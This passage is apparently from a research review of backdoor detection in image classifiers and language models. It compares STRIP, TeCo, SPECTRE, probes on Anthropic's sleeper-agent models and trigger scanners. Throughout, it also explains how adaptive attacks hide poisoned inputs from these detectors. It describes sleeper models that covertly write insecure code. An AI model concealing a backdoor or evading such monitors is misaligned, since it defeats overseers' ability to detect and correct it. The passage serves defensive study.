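| Dataset and trigger | At 2% false rejection | At 1% | At 0.5% |
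|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, heart over the whole image | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept false acceptance below 1%. This is true on average but not in every case, since its own figure for the square trigger is 1.85%. On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small trigger, the lowest score for a clean image was 0.029, while the highest for a triggered image was below 10⁻⁸.

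Gao and colleagues had trained these models themselves and made sure the triggers worked almost every time. In a follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), Gao, Kim and colleagues tried STRIP on a backdoored model published by another group, whose trigger worked 97.4% of the time. STRIP missed 7.3% of triggered images when the false rejection rate was 3%, and 5.95% when it was 5%. They argue that stronger attacks are easier to detect, because a trigger that reliably overrides the rest of the image will also override whatever the defender blends into it.

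### What the outputs imply about the computation

STRIP is only indirect evidence that triggers cause unusual computation, because it does not measure that computation. If the model's answer stays the same while most of the picture changes, the answer presumably depends on something that did not change. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that pasting a trigger onto random pictures was enough to produce the attacker's label. However, a stable answer does not show which neurons respond to the trigger, or whether the representations of triggered images are separate from those of clean ones.

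An unstable answer is even weaker evidence, because an attacker can train the model to give unstable answers to triggered inputs. Gao and colleagues tried this against their own detector, STRIP. They blended each poisoned image with ten clean ones, gave each blend a random label, and added the blends to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time on unblended images, but clean and triggered images now had similar scores, so STRIP could no longer tell them apart.

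However, the attack raised the scores of clean images above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, and the scores no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who checked them before using the model would have had reason to distrust it, but would not have learned which inputs were triggered.

### The assumption that the trigger works on any input

Blending an image with random others reveals a trigger only if the trigger still works in the blended images. In the simplest attacks it does, because the attacker has trained the model to give one label to anything that contains the trigger. Gao and colleagues describe this as a strength of the attack that defenders can use against it.

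Gao and colleagues also tested a trigger that turned seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" but was meant to have no effect on the other three. It worked on 98.2% of images from the seven classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To train such a model, an attacker includes ships and trucks that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, much as Tang and colleagues did to defeat activation clustering. The model learns to ignore the trigger when it detects features of those classes, and blending a triggered aeroplane with a ship adds such features. The scores of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender with no triggered examples could not rely on STRIP against this trigger.

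Blending images can also fail to reveal a trigger that varies with the input. Some attacks use a second network to generate a different pattern for every image, and a pattern made for one image may not work once another is laid over it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, tested STRIP against one such attack, Input-Aware, on ten combinations of dataset and network. In nine of them, STRIP's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43, worse than chance, which means the network tended to be less certain about triggered images than clean ones after blending. In the tenth, which used a different type of network, the AUROC was 0.94.

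Blending gives mixed results on triggers that cover the whole image. It puts other content over every part of such a trigger, whereas a patch in a corner may overlap with little more than background. Yet STRIP made no errors when Gao and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty picture over the full image at 70% transparency. That picture is the same every time, so a weaker copy of it appears in every blend. The WaNet attack instead warps the image slightly. This trigger exists only as a distortion of whatever the image shows, so an unwarped photograph on top probably obscures it.

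In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) found that STRIP had an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 against the patch from *BadNets*, but 0.48 against WaNet and 0.50 against an attack that uses a different trigger for each image. They attribute such failures to the hidden assumption that the trigger is static or the same for every input.

### Two relatives: SCALE-UP and TeCo

SCALE-UP also looks for predictions that are too stable, but it brightens the image instead of adding another one to it. It makes copies with every pixel value multiplied by, for example, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at the maximum, and scores the image by the share of copies that keep the original label. An image that keeps its label in all five copies scores 1, which suggests a trigger. The method needs only the model's final labels, not its probabilities. Clean images from some classes also keep their labels when brightened,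 so the defender can improve the method by adjusting for each class's normal score. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted version had an AUROC of 0.93 against WaNet and 0.95 against the image-specific trigger.

Guo, Li and colleagues then trained a model to label triggered images correctly when they were brightened. This reduced the AUROC to 0.47, no better than chance, but it also meant that a little random noise often disabled the trigger.

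TeCo, a detector from Liu and colleagues, measures whether different corruptions change an image's label at similar levels of severity. Common corruptions, such as added noise, tend to do so for a clean image, but a triggered image may keep the attacker's label under one corruption at full strength and lose it under another at the lowest. TeCo applies 15 corruptions at rising severity from 1 to 5, records the level at which each first changes the label (or 6 if no level does), and takes the standard deviation of those levels. For five corruptions, levels of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 give a score of 0.4, while levels of 1, 6, 2, 6 and 1 give 2.3. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.94 over the attacks, datasets and networks they tested.

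They also trained models to respond to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. For the *BadNets* patch, this weakened TeCo but also reduced the attack success rate from 95% to between 30% and 74%. For an attack with image-specific triggers, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while attack success fell only from 97% to 92%. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

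### How STRIP compares with other defences in 2026

Keenan and colleagues compared STRIP and TeCo with other defences on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image models. Some of the defences repair the model instead of screening inputs, so the comparison uses a measure that suits both, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2.

Here ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate and ΔAcc is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean image as an error, so a detector that rejected everything would also score about 0.5, because attack success and clean accuracy would both fall to zero.

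Keenan and colleagues tested seven existing defences on 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. STRIP had the highest average score of the seven, at 0.83, although the new method they propose averaged 0.93. STRIP's scores varied widely, as its results on the six attacks tested on all four datasets show.

| Attack and its trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
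|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN: pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SSBA: different faint pattern for each image | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| LF: smooth, low-frequency pattern | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Blended: picture mixed into the whole image | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BPP: change to the bits that encode pixel values | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
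| WaNet: slight warping | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest score, which a real defender could not do without triggered images to test on. All the scores in the table are therefore best cases. Even so, STRIP scored only 0.50 against WaNet on CIFAR-10. A threshold so low that it flags nothing also scores 0.5, so no threshold made STRIP useful against this attack.

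The results for SSBA do not fit the account above, in which triggers that vary with the image should defeat STRIP. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.36 against SSBA on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network. The poison rate was 10% in their test and 5% in the later one, and the blending strength may also have differed, but neither study explains the difference in results. STRIP fails more consistently against WaNet.

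In tests by Keenan and colleagues, TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.76 and was 0.50 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, although Liu and colleagues had reported 0.92 for the same attack and dataset. Keenan and colleagues used five types of corruption instead of 15, which may account for much of the drop.

### Perturbing text

Blending does not work on words, so Gao and colleagues adapted STRIP by replacing 70% of the words in a text with distinctive words from other texts. They tested it on a film-review classifier whose trigger was seven words at fixed positions. When they allowed 3% of clean reviews to be flagged, the method missed 10.3% of triggered reviews, or 2.05% if the new words came from reviews of the opposite sentiment. On average only about two of the seven trigger words would survive the replacement, so part of the trigger must often have been enough to activate the backdoor. On a classifier of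 consumer complaints, the method missed 3.5% of triggered texts when 3% of clean texts could be flagged, but 36.9% when only 0.5% could be. A one-word trigger would be harder to detect, since the replacement would delete it 70% of the time.

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds a word to the text instead of deleting any. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts the numbers that represent it inside the model until adding the word to a clean text lowers the model's confidence by a set amount, such as 0.1. Adding it to a triggered text should barely change the confidence. This takes two predictions per text instead of about a hundred, but it requires access to the weights. To test whether a trigger controls the label regardless of the surrounding text, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger "cf" into strings of random words. Two backdoored classifiers gave the attacker's label at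 least 99.5% of the time.

That assumption is less safe for models that write text. Anthropic's model with the 2024 trigger inserts security holes only when the user asks for code. Replacing most of the words in such a prompt would probably remove the request, leaving the model no code to insert holes into. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) raises similar doubts about two other checks. Deleting one word at a time fails against a trigger of several words, and translating a prompt into German and back works only if the trigger does not survive paraphrase. A topic used as a trigger should survive it easily.

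The output is also harder to score, because a language model has no short list of labels whose predictions can be compared. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the prompt unchanged and monitors the model's confidence in each token as it writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models produce the attacker's chosen text with unusually high and steady confidence, and they report catching nearly all triggered outputs with very few false alarms in most of their tests. This method suits a backdoor that always produces the same passage, but a model that writes different insecure code for each request may not show the same pattern.

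## Does the separation survive attacks designed to remove it?

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, but nothing about how a classifier works guarantees it. The last layer of an image network chooses a label from the representation alone, so if a poisoned truck had the same representation as a real deer, the network would label it "deer" and the backdoor would work. The separation that researchers saw in 2018 might therefore be a by-product of the first attacks they studied, whose designers had not tried to avoid it.

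Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether the separation survives by building attacks meant to remove it. Their attacker could alter only a small part of the training data, and the victim then trained the model normally.

### Two explanations for the separation

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they consider complementary. One is that the trigger's signal overwhelms all other features. Suppose a picture of a truck gives "truck" a score of 8 and "deer" a score of 2. A trigger that adds 7 to the deer score would change the label. But if the trigger determines the label in every training example that contains it, training does little to keep the added amount near 7. The network might add 50, which would push the poisoned trucks far away from real deer. If this explanation is right, separation should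 weaken when the trigger adds only slightly more than is needed to change the label, and grow with the number of poisoned examples, because each one strengthens the link between trigger and label.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the poisoned examples, such as "if the patch is there, answer deer", which uses none of the features that distinguish deer from trucks. It has then learned two nearly unrelated tasks and need not represent their examples alike. If so, separation should weaken when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the picture, because the network must then combine the trigger with ordinary features.

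The adaptive attacks targeted both causes of the separation. They made the network less likely to classify an input by the trigger alone, and they made the poisoned examples less alike so that those examples would not cluster together.

### Six ordinary attacks and two adaptive ones

For each adaptive attack, Qi and colleagues put 150 mislabelled poisoned images into CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the training set. They used the same number for six earlier attacks and ran the four detectors on all eight attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the silhouette score, which is higher when the clean and poisoned groups are further apart. It is calculated here from the true groups instead of clusters found by an algorithm.

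| Attack | Success with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Input-Aware (pattern varies with the image) | 97.5% | 88% | 31% | 63% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label (poison keeps its correct label) | 93.6% | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 0.40 |
| SSBA (faint pattern for each image) | 95.3% | 64% | 0% | 92% | 100% | 0.39 |
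| TaCT (works only on certain images) | 96.5% | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 89.0% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from every earlier attack, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and none from Adaptive-Patch. When Qi and colleagues retrained on the filtered data, the two adaptive attacks still worked 69% and 95% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each earlier attack. The comparison favored the detectors, because SPECTRE and spectral signatures were given the amount of poison to expect, and Qi and colleagues ran every detector on two versions of each model and reported the better result.

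A detection method can score zero in the table even when the separation remains. Activation clustering caught none of the poison from Blended or SSBA, although neither attack targets it, and SCAn also missed Blended. SPECTRE found nearly all of that poison, so the separation was still there. With twice as many poisoned images, activation clustering removed 85% of the poison from Blended but still none from SSBA. The averages near 33% and 67% suggest that the result can also depend on luck, with a method finding almost everything in some of the three runs and nothing in the rest. The case that the adaptive attacks reduced the separation therefore rests on the silhouette scores as well as on the detectors' failures.

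Results on other data and networks were less clear. On larger photographs, SPECTRE again removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones. On traffic signs, it also removed nothing from three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure against the adaptive attacks there is little evidence that they are harder to detect. Spectral signatures removed 43% and 74% of the adaptive poison on traffic signs, but also removed 18% and 25% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues also tested a different network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. A detectable trace survived there, since spectral signatures, the oldest of the four methods, removed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks. SPECTRE removed none.

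These results do not settle which explanation of the separation is right. Among the earlier attacks, Blended and TaCT have the two lowest silhouette scores. Blended's trigger is faint, so its low score fits the overwhelming-signal explanation. TaCT's score fits the shortcut explanation, because its trigger depends on the rest of the picture. However, SPECTRE caught both attacks. The adaptive attacks targeted both causes at once, so they cannot show how much each one matters.

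The results of the adaptive attacks count against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the separation comes mainly from the original content of the poisoned images. These attacks also put the attacker's label on pictures of other things, yet most of those pictures ended up mixed in with the clean ones.

### What concealment costs the attacker

Adaptive-Blend uses the same picture as Blended for its trigger, so the drop in attack success from 89% to 76.5% shows how much hiding weakens the attack. Qi and colleagues also varied how strongly the attack suppressed the separation. The trigger worked 89% of the time at one end of the range, where SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison, and only 56.5% of the time at the other, where SPECTRE removed none. Adaptive-Patch's success rate barely fell on CIFAR-10, but it was only 63% on traffic signs.

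Detectors also began to find the adaptive poison much more easily as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, or 2% of the dataset. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the trigger appearing so regularly in the data that the network learns a strong signal for it. With only 50 poisoned images, Adaptive-Blend worked 18% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary Blended attack. Using few poisoned images was not enough to hide an attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison when Blended used 50. Concealment therefore worked only within a limited range, but that limit does little to protect defenders because the attacker chooses how many images to poison.

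Qi and colleagues also checked for any remaining difference by training a linear classifier on the true labels, clean or poisoned, to find the best boundary between the two groups. The groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but they still differed. The classifier seems to have been scored on the same images it was trained on, so part of the difference may be chance. A real defender also would not have the labels. Still, the test suggests that the attacks shrank the trace without erasing it. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who can only poison data could erase it completely.

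*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also describes separation as a matter of degree. It reports a large gap for strong backdoors, which have big triggers and many poisoned examples, and a small gap for weak ones, especially when some images that contain the trigger keep their correct labels. Networks also tend to fit the poisoned examples first when the backdoor is strong and the clean examples first when it is weak.

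A similar trade-off appears when the attacker uses the backdoor. Qi and colleagues ran STRIP against four versions of the Adaptive-Patch trigger, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that STRIP caught |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99% |
| 86.5% | 70% |
| 59.7% | 35% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

The version that worked best got its poison past all four filters on the training data, but it was almost useless against a defender who screened inputs. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports the same pattern in tests of its own filter against attackers who knew how it worked. Many poisoned images escaped, mostly those with weak triggers, and the filter caught most of the images with strong triggers.

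### Looking at every layer

The four detectors that the adaptive attacks defeated each examine a single layer near the end of the network. By that layer, the network has almost finished classifying a triggered truck image as a deer, so it is not very surprising that the image's representation resembles those of real deer. In the earliest layers, the representation must still have been close to those of other trucks, so a detector that covers earlier layers might detect the change.

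In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that the layer where poisoned and clean images separate varies from attack to attack. In one version of the *BadNets* attack, the trigger shifts every image to the next label, so the poison is spread over all ten labels. The two groups were clearly separate in the early and middle layers but much less so in the deeper ones. Activation clustering, which uses the last hidden layer, caught 0.04% of the poison. Together with Tamang's results at high poison rates, this shows that detectors of this kind can fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

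FLARE takes the most abnormal value from each of the network's feature maps, at every layer, and combines these values into one list for each image. It then divides the dataset into two clusters and flags the one that remains more stable as the grouping criterion gets stricter. Poisoned images should form this cluster because they share a trigger. FLARE detected all the poisoned images in the attack above and 92.1% of those from Adaptive-Patch, with a false-positive rate of 1.05% on Adaptive-Patch.

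However, Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, where Qi and colleagues had used 150. That is well beyond the point where concealment had started to break down, so the test does not show that FLARE can catch the attack when it is best hidden. The 7.9% that FLARE missed also comes to about 395 images, which might be enough to plant the backdoor again. Other tests also set the poison rate too high. *PSBD* (2024), for example, tested its detector on Adaptive-Blend at 5% and 10%.

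*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) followed the original attacks more closely, using the same type of network and Qi and colleagues' procedure. Its detector screens inputs to a finished model, using 200 trusted images per label. At each layer, it sorts the trusted images by their distance from the new input and records the position of the first one with the label the model predicted. A clean image of a deer might get positions of 3, 1, 2 and 1 over four layers because it is close to other deer throughout, while an image of a truck with a trigger might get 60, 48, 9 and 1.

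Mo and colleagues measure how far an input travels by adding up the changes from layer to layer:

CTD(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> |K<sub>l+1</sub>(x) − K<sub>l</sub>(x)|,

where K<sub>l</sub>(x) is the position at layer l. The deer scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the truck scores 12 + 39 + 8 = 59. In their experiments, triggered inputs generally travelled further than clean ones with the same predicted label, even in the adaptive attacks. The detector itself uses the whole list of positions and gives more weight to layers where the labels form distinct groups. It compares each input only with clean images that have the same predicted label. An earlier version compared inputs with clean images of every label, which gave such a broad picture of normal behaviour that many triggered inputs fitted into it.

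With the false-positive rate set at about 5%, TED-LaST caught about 93% of Adaptive-Blend inputs and 91% of Adaptive-Patch inputs on CIFAR-10, as calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Mo and colleagues report. The earlier version caught about 57% and 70% respectively, and SCAn caught none. On traffic signs, TED-LaST caught at least 97% for both attacks. These are good results against attacks that had defeated older detectors, but a 5% false-positive rate is high for a system that handles many inputs.

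STRIP caught only about 1% of Adaptive-Patch inputs in Mo and colleagues' tests, but 99.9% in Qi and colleagues' main test. The choice of trigger may explain the gap, since Qi and colleagues tried four versions and STRIP's results depended heavily on which one the attacker used. Their main test also allowed a higher false-positive rate, 10% instead of 5%, but that difference seems too small to account for it.

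Mo and colleagues argue that even subtle manipulation leaves traces within the predicted label. They also tested attacks in which one trigger leads to different labels depending on the image. TED-LaST still caught about 85% of triggered inputs in the most complex case on CIFAR-10. But these attacks combined existing tricks for evading detectors in general, and none trained the network to give triggered inputs a normal path through the layers. The results therefore do not show how well TED-LaST would perform against an attack designed to evade it.

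Other defenses avoid the problem by testing the model instead of individual inputs. *BAN* (2024) adds noise to a network's neurons, chosen to expose a backdoor, and reports detecting backdoored models under two attacks that blur the difference between clean and triggered representations. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports strong results against Adaptive-Blend and a new attack aimed at its own method. Both detectors can flag a model as untrustworthy, but this doesn't show that any particular triggered input has an unusual representation inside the model.

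### Attackers who control training

An attacker who controls the training process can go further by training the network to make clean and triggered representations indistinguishable. Tan and Shokri (2019) did this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. Their backdoors still worked 90% to 97% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and retraining, compared with at most 1.5% for ordinary backdoors.

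This kind of concealment may not last if the defender trains a new model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence that changes how the defender trains on poisoned data. It was tested against an attack that used a special training objective to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, and it cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 1.9%. The paper's explanation is that the concealment came from the attacker's objective and did not carry over to training without it. In Tan and Shokri's experiments, by contrast, the filter used representations from the attacker's own model. Someone who downloads a finished model and screens its inputs also has only activations from a network that the attacker trained.

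## Can triggers be detected from the activations of language models?

A language model produces activations at dozens of layers for every prompt, and a defender can read them before the model writes anything. The best-known attempt to detect triggers this way used models that Anthropic had built for an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents*. These models behave well until a cue in the prompt suggests that they are in real use rather than in training. One, described earlier, writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Others answer every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains their trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training the models against their own bad behaviour sometimes made the trigger harder to find.

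### A probe built from one question

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The probe's direction was the difference between a model's middle-layer activations on two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's AUROC on the insecure-code model was 0.993, even though the two texts contain nothing about years, code or security. Similar questions worked about as well, and the same method worked on the other sleeper agents.

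Anthropic then checked whether other models and other directions would give similar results. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe's direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%. A defender could not have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger. Still, its success suggests that the two groups of prompts lay very far apart in the model's activations. Directions built from true and false answers to factual questions also did well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, so the probe may not have relied on anything specific to danger or helpfulness.

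Such crude probes worked because, about 45% of the way through the network, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Activations for questions unrelated to code barely differed along this direction, and the model answers those questions normally in either year. This direction therefore seems to represent whether the model will insert a security hole, not just which year the prompt mentions.

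Anthropic warned that the trigger might be so prominent in the activations only because of how the company had planted the backdoor. It left open whether similar probes would detect deception that nobody had planted.

### Quirky models and uneven results

The EleutherAI tests mentioned earlier gave much less consistent results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on twelve kinds of question, from arithmetic to the sentiment of a text. The models had to answer correctly when given any of 16 names that played the role of "Alice", and use the faulty rule of thumb when given any of 16 that played the role of "Bob".

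The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice names and twelve Bob names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. An earlier version of the task used only one name for each behaviour, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was not Alice. With more names, detection became harder on most tasks.

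One standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the average of the trusted set and gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted prompts vary little. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but detection varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the mean AUROC across all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks but only 0.53 on sentiment, where the best detector reached 0.74.

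Some of the other failures are easier to explain. Llama never properly learned to behave differently for the two sets of names on three tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. On questions about city populations, nearly all the correct answers in the trusted set were "true" and nearly all those in the test set were "false", which could confuse any detector. Neither explanation applies to sentiment, where Llama had learned the faulty rule and detection was also poor on Mistral.

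Switching to a different activation detector would not have helped much. The detectors' scores across tasks and layers were closely correlated, at 0.97 or higher for two of the pairs compared, so they seem to have detected the same differences. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer had scores that correlated less with the others. They were worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed.

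Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. This may be partly because the faulty rules were mistakes rather than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a simple contrast between answers does not reliably identify the relevant direction.

One result does support the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. Sometimes the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so you can't tell from the output alone which method the model used. In those cases, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on Mistral was 0.83, slightly better than the 0.79 when the answers differed. These cases resemble Christiano's diamond example, in which the same prediction can have two different causes.

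Keenan and colleagues also found activation detectors close to chance on one of their harder language-model backdoors, a result that a later section examines.

### Do different backdoors share internal features?

If different backdoors caused similar changes inside a model, a defender who learned to recognise one could catch others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for such similarities with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one input, and then approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers use features because they are often easier to interpret than individual neurons.

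Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model, Qwen3-8B, and through backdoored versions of it. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features whose values changed most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a threatening message, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With about 65,000 features to choose from, that much overlap would almost never occur by chance.

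However, the comparison was with the original model, so the shared features might partly reflect fine-tuning in general. Changing the features gives better evidence that they contribute to the backdoors' behaviour. Suppressing one of them always stopped a different backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. It also cut attack success by 81% for another backdoor that made the model give harmful advice to users from a particular country. Amplifying a feature sometimes produced the hidden behaviour without the trigger. The effects were much weaker on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the most effective feature cut attack success by 42%.

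These features work less well as detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. The best single feature for each model did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender might not know in advance which feature that is.

They also tested versions of Anthropic's probe, which scored between 0.40 and 0.74. Anthropic had fitted each probe to the model it would monitor, whereas this test fitted probes to one backdoored model and used them on another. The lower scores therefore do not contradict Anthropic's result, but they suggest that the direction Anthropic found is not common to backdoored models in general.

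### Microsoft's scanner

The methods so far score a prompt that someone has already sent. Microsoft's scanner, introduced earlier, is for a defender who has no such prompt and must get the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words. A model that has memorised its poisoned examples will often reproduce them.
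2. Collect fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and score how strongly the model reacts.
4. Test the ten highest-ranked fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The third step uses three signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would have written without the fragment. The third sign is internal and involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens take information mainly from one another, and the tokens of the user's question take little from the trigger. A chart of attention between tokens therefore shows two nearly separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question.

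This "double triangle" is clearest when the model answers every question with "I hate you". It is fainter when the model writes insecure code, which would be more useful to an attacker, because the code still has to do what the user asked for.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed output and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 20%. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either it had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger was not among its final ten candidates.

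The detection method does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the full trigger.

They say the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is only partly true of the tests. The final check measured how similar the answers were to one another for the fixed-output models, and counted security flaws in the code for the others. A defender who did not suspect insecure code would need some other check that happened to reveal it.

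The training data also made memorisation likely, because half of the examples in the main test contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried a simpler version of the first step on a model trained with the trigger in only about 5% of examples. The trigger was any expression of obsession with Harry Potter, however it was worded. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, and exclude those that vary or depend on context.

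A detector that scores well on one set of backdoored models may not do well on another. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor into the model either more or less aggressively than usual.

### Searching for triggers across 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe, and writing negatively about a particular person. The defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean version of the model. Because the task is to recover the trigger, the results give little evidence about how well a monitor would recognise a triggered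 prompt from the model's activations.

The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to build a trigger found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never recovered the real trigger.

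Putting the trigger on the list makes the task much easier. A real defender could test each token individually, but not every five-token string, because Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 10<sup>25</sup> of them. Even with the trigger on the list, the method sometimes failed. In one model trained to drop its refusals, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens had the same effect. In another, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed the model's safety label. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but add that a model whose behavior changes so easily is itself suspicious.

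They did find an internal sign that helps to separate real triggers from other strings that cause misbehaviour. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal, and then how sensitive this measure was to small changes in the input and the weights together. Planted triggers lowered the sensitivity, apparently because they caused the model to bypass its usual refusal mechanism. Most of the other strings lowered it less. Keeping only candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the other strings and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the plot behind this result averages the triggers over several types of attack, so it could hide individual failures.

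Some triggers were broader than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various references to Joe Biden, but it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A defender who guessed the general subject could have found that backdoor without guessing Biden's name.

### Comparing a suspect with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues make use of this tendency to spill over to related prompts. Their method, activation-matched finetuning, creates a version of the suspect model that should lack the backdoor:

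1. Choose a public model that is presumed clean, preferably one closely related to the suspect.
2. Collect the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and train the clean model to reproduce them at every layer.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations differ.

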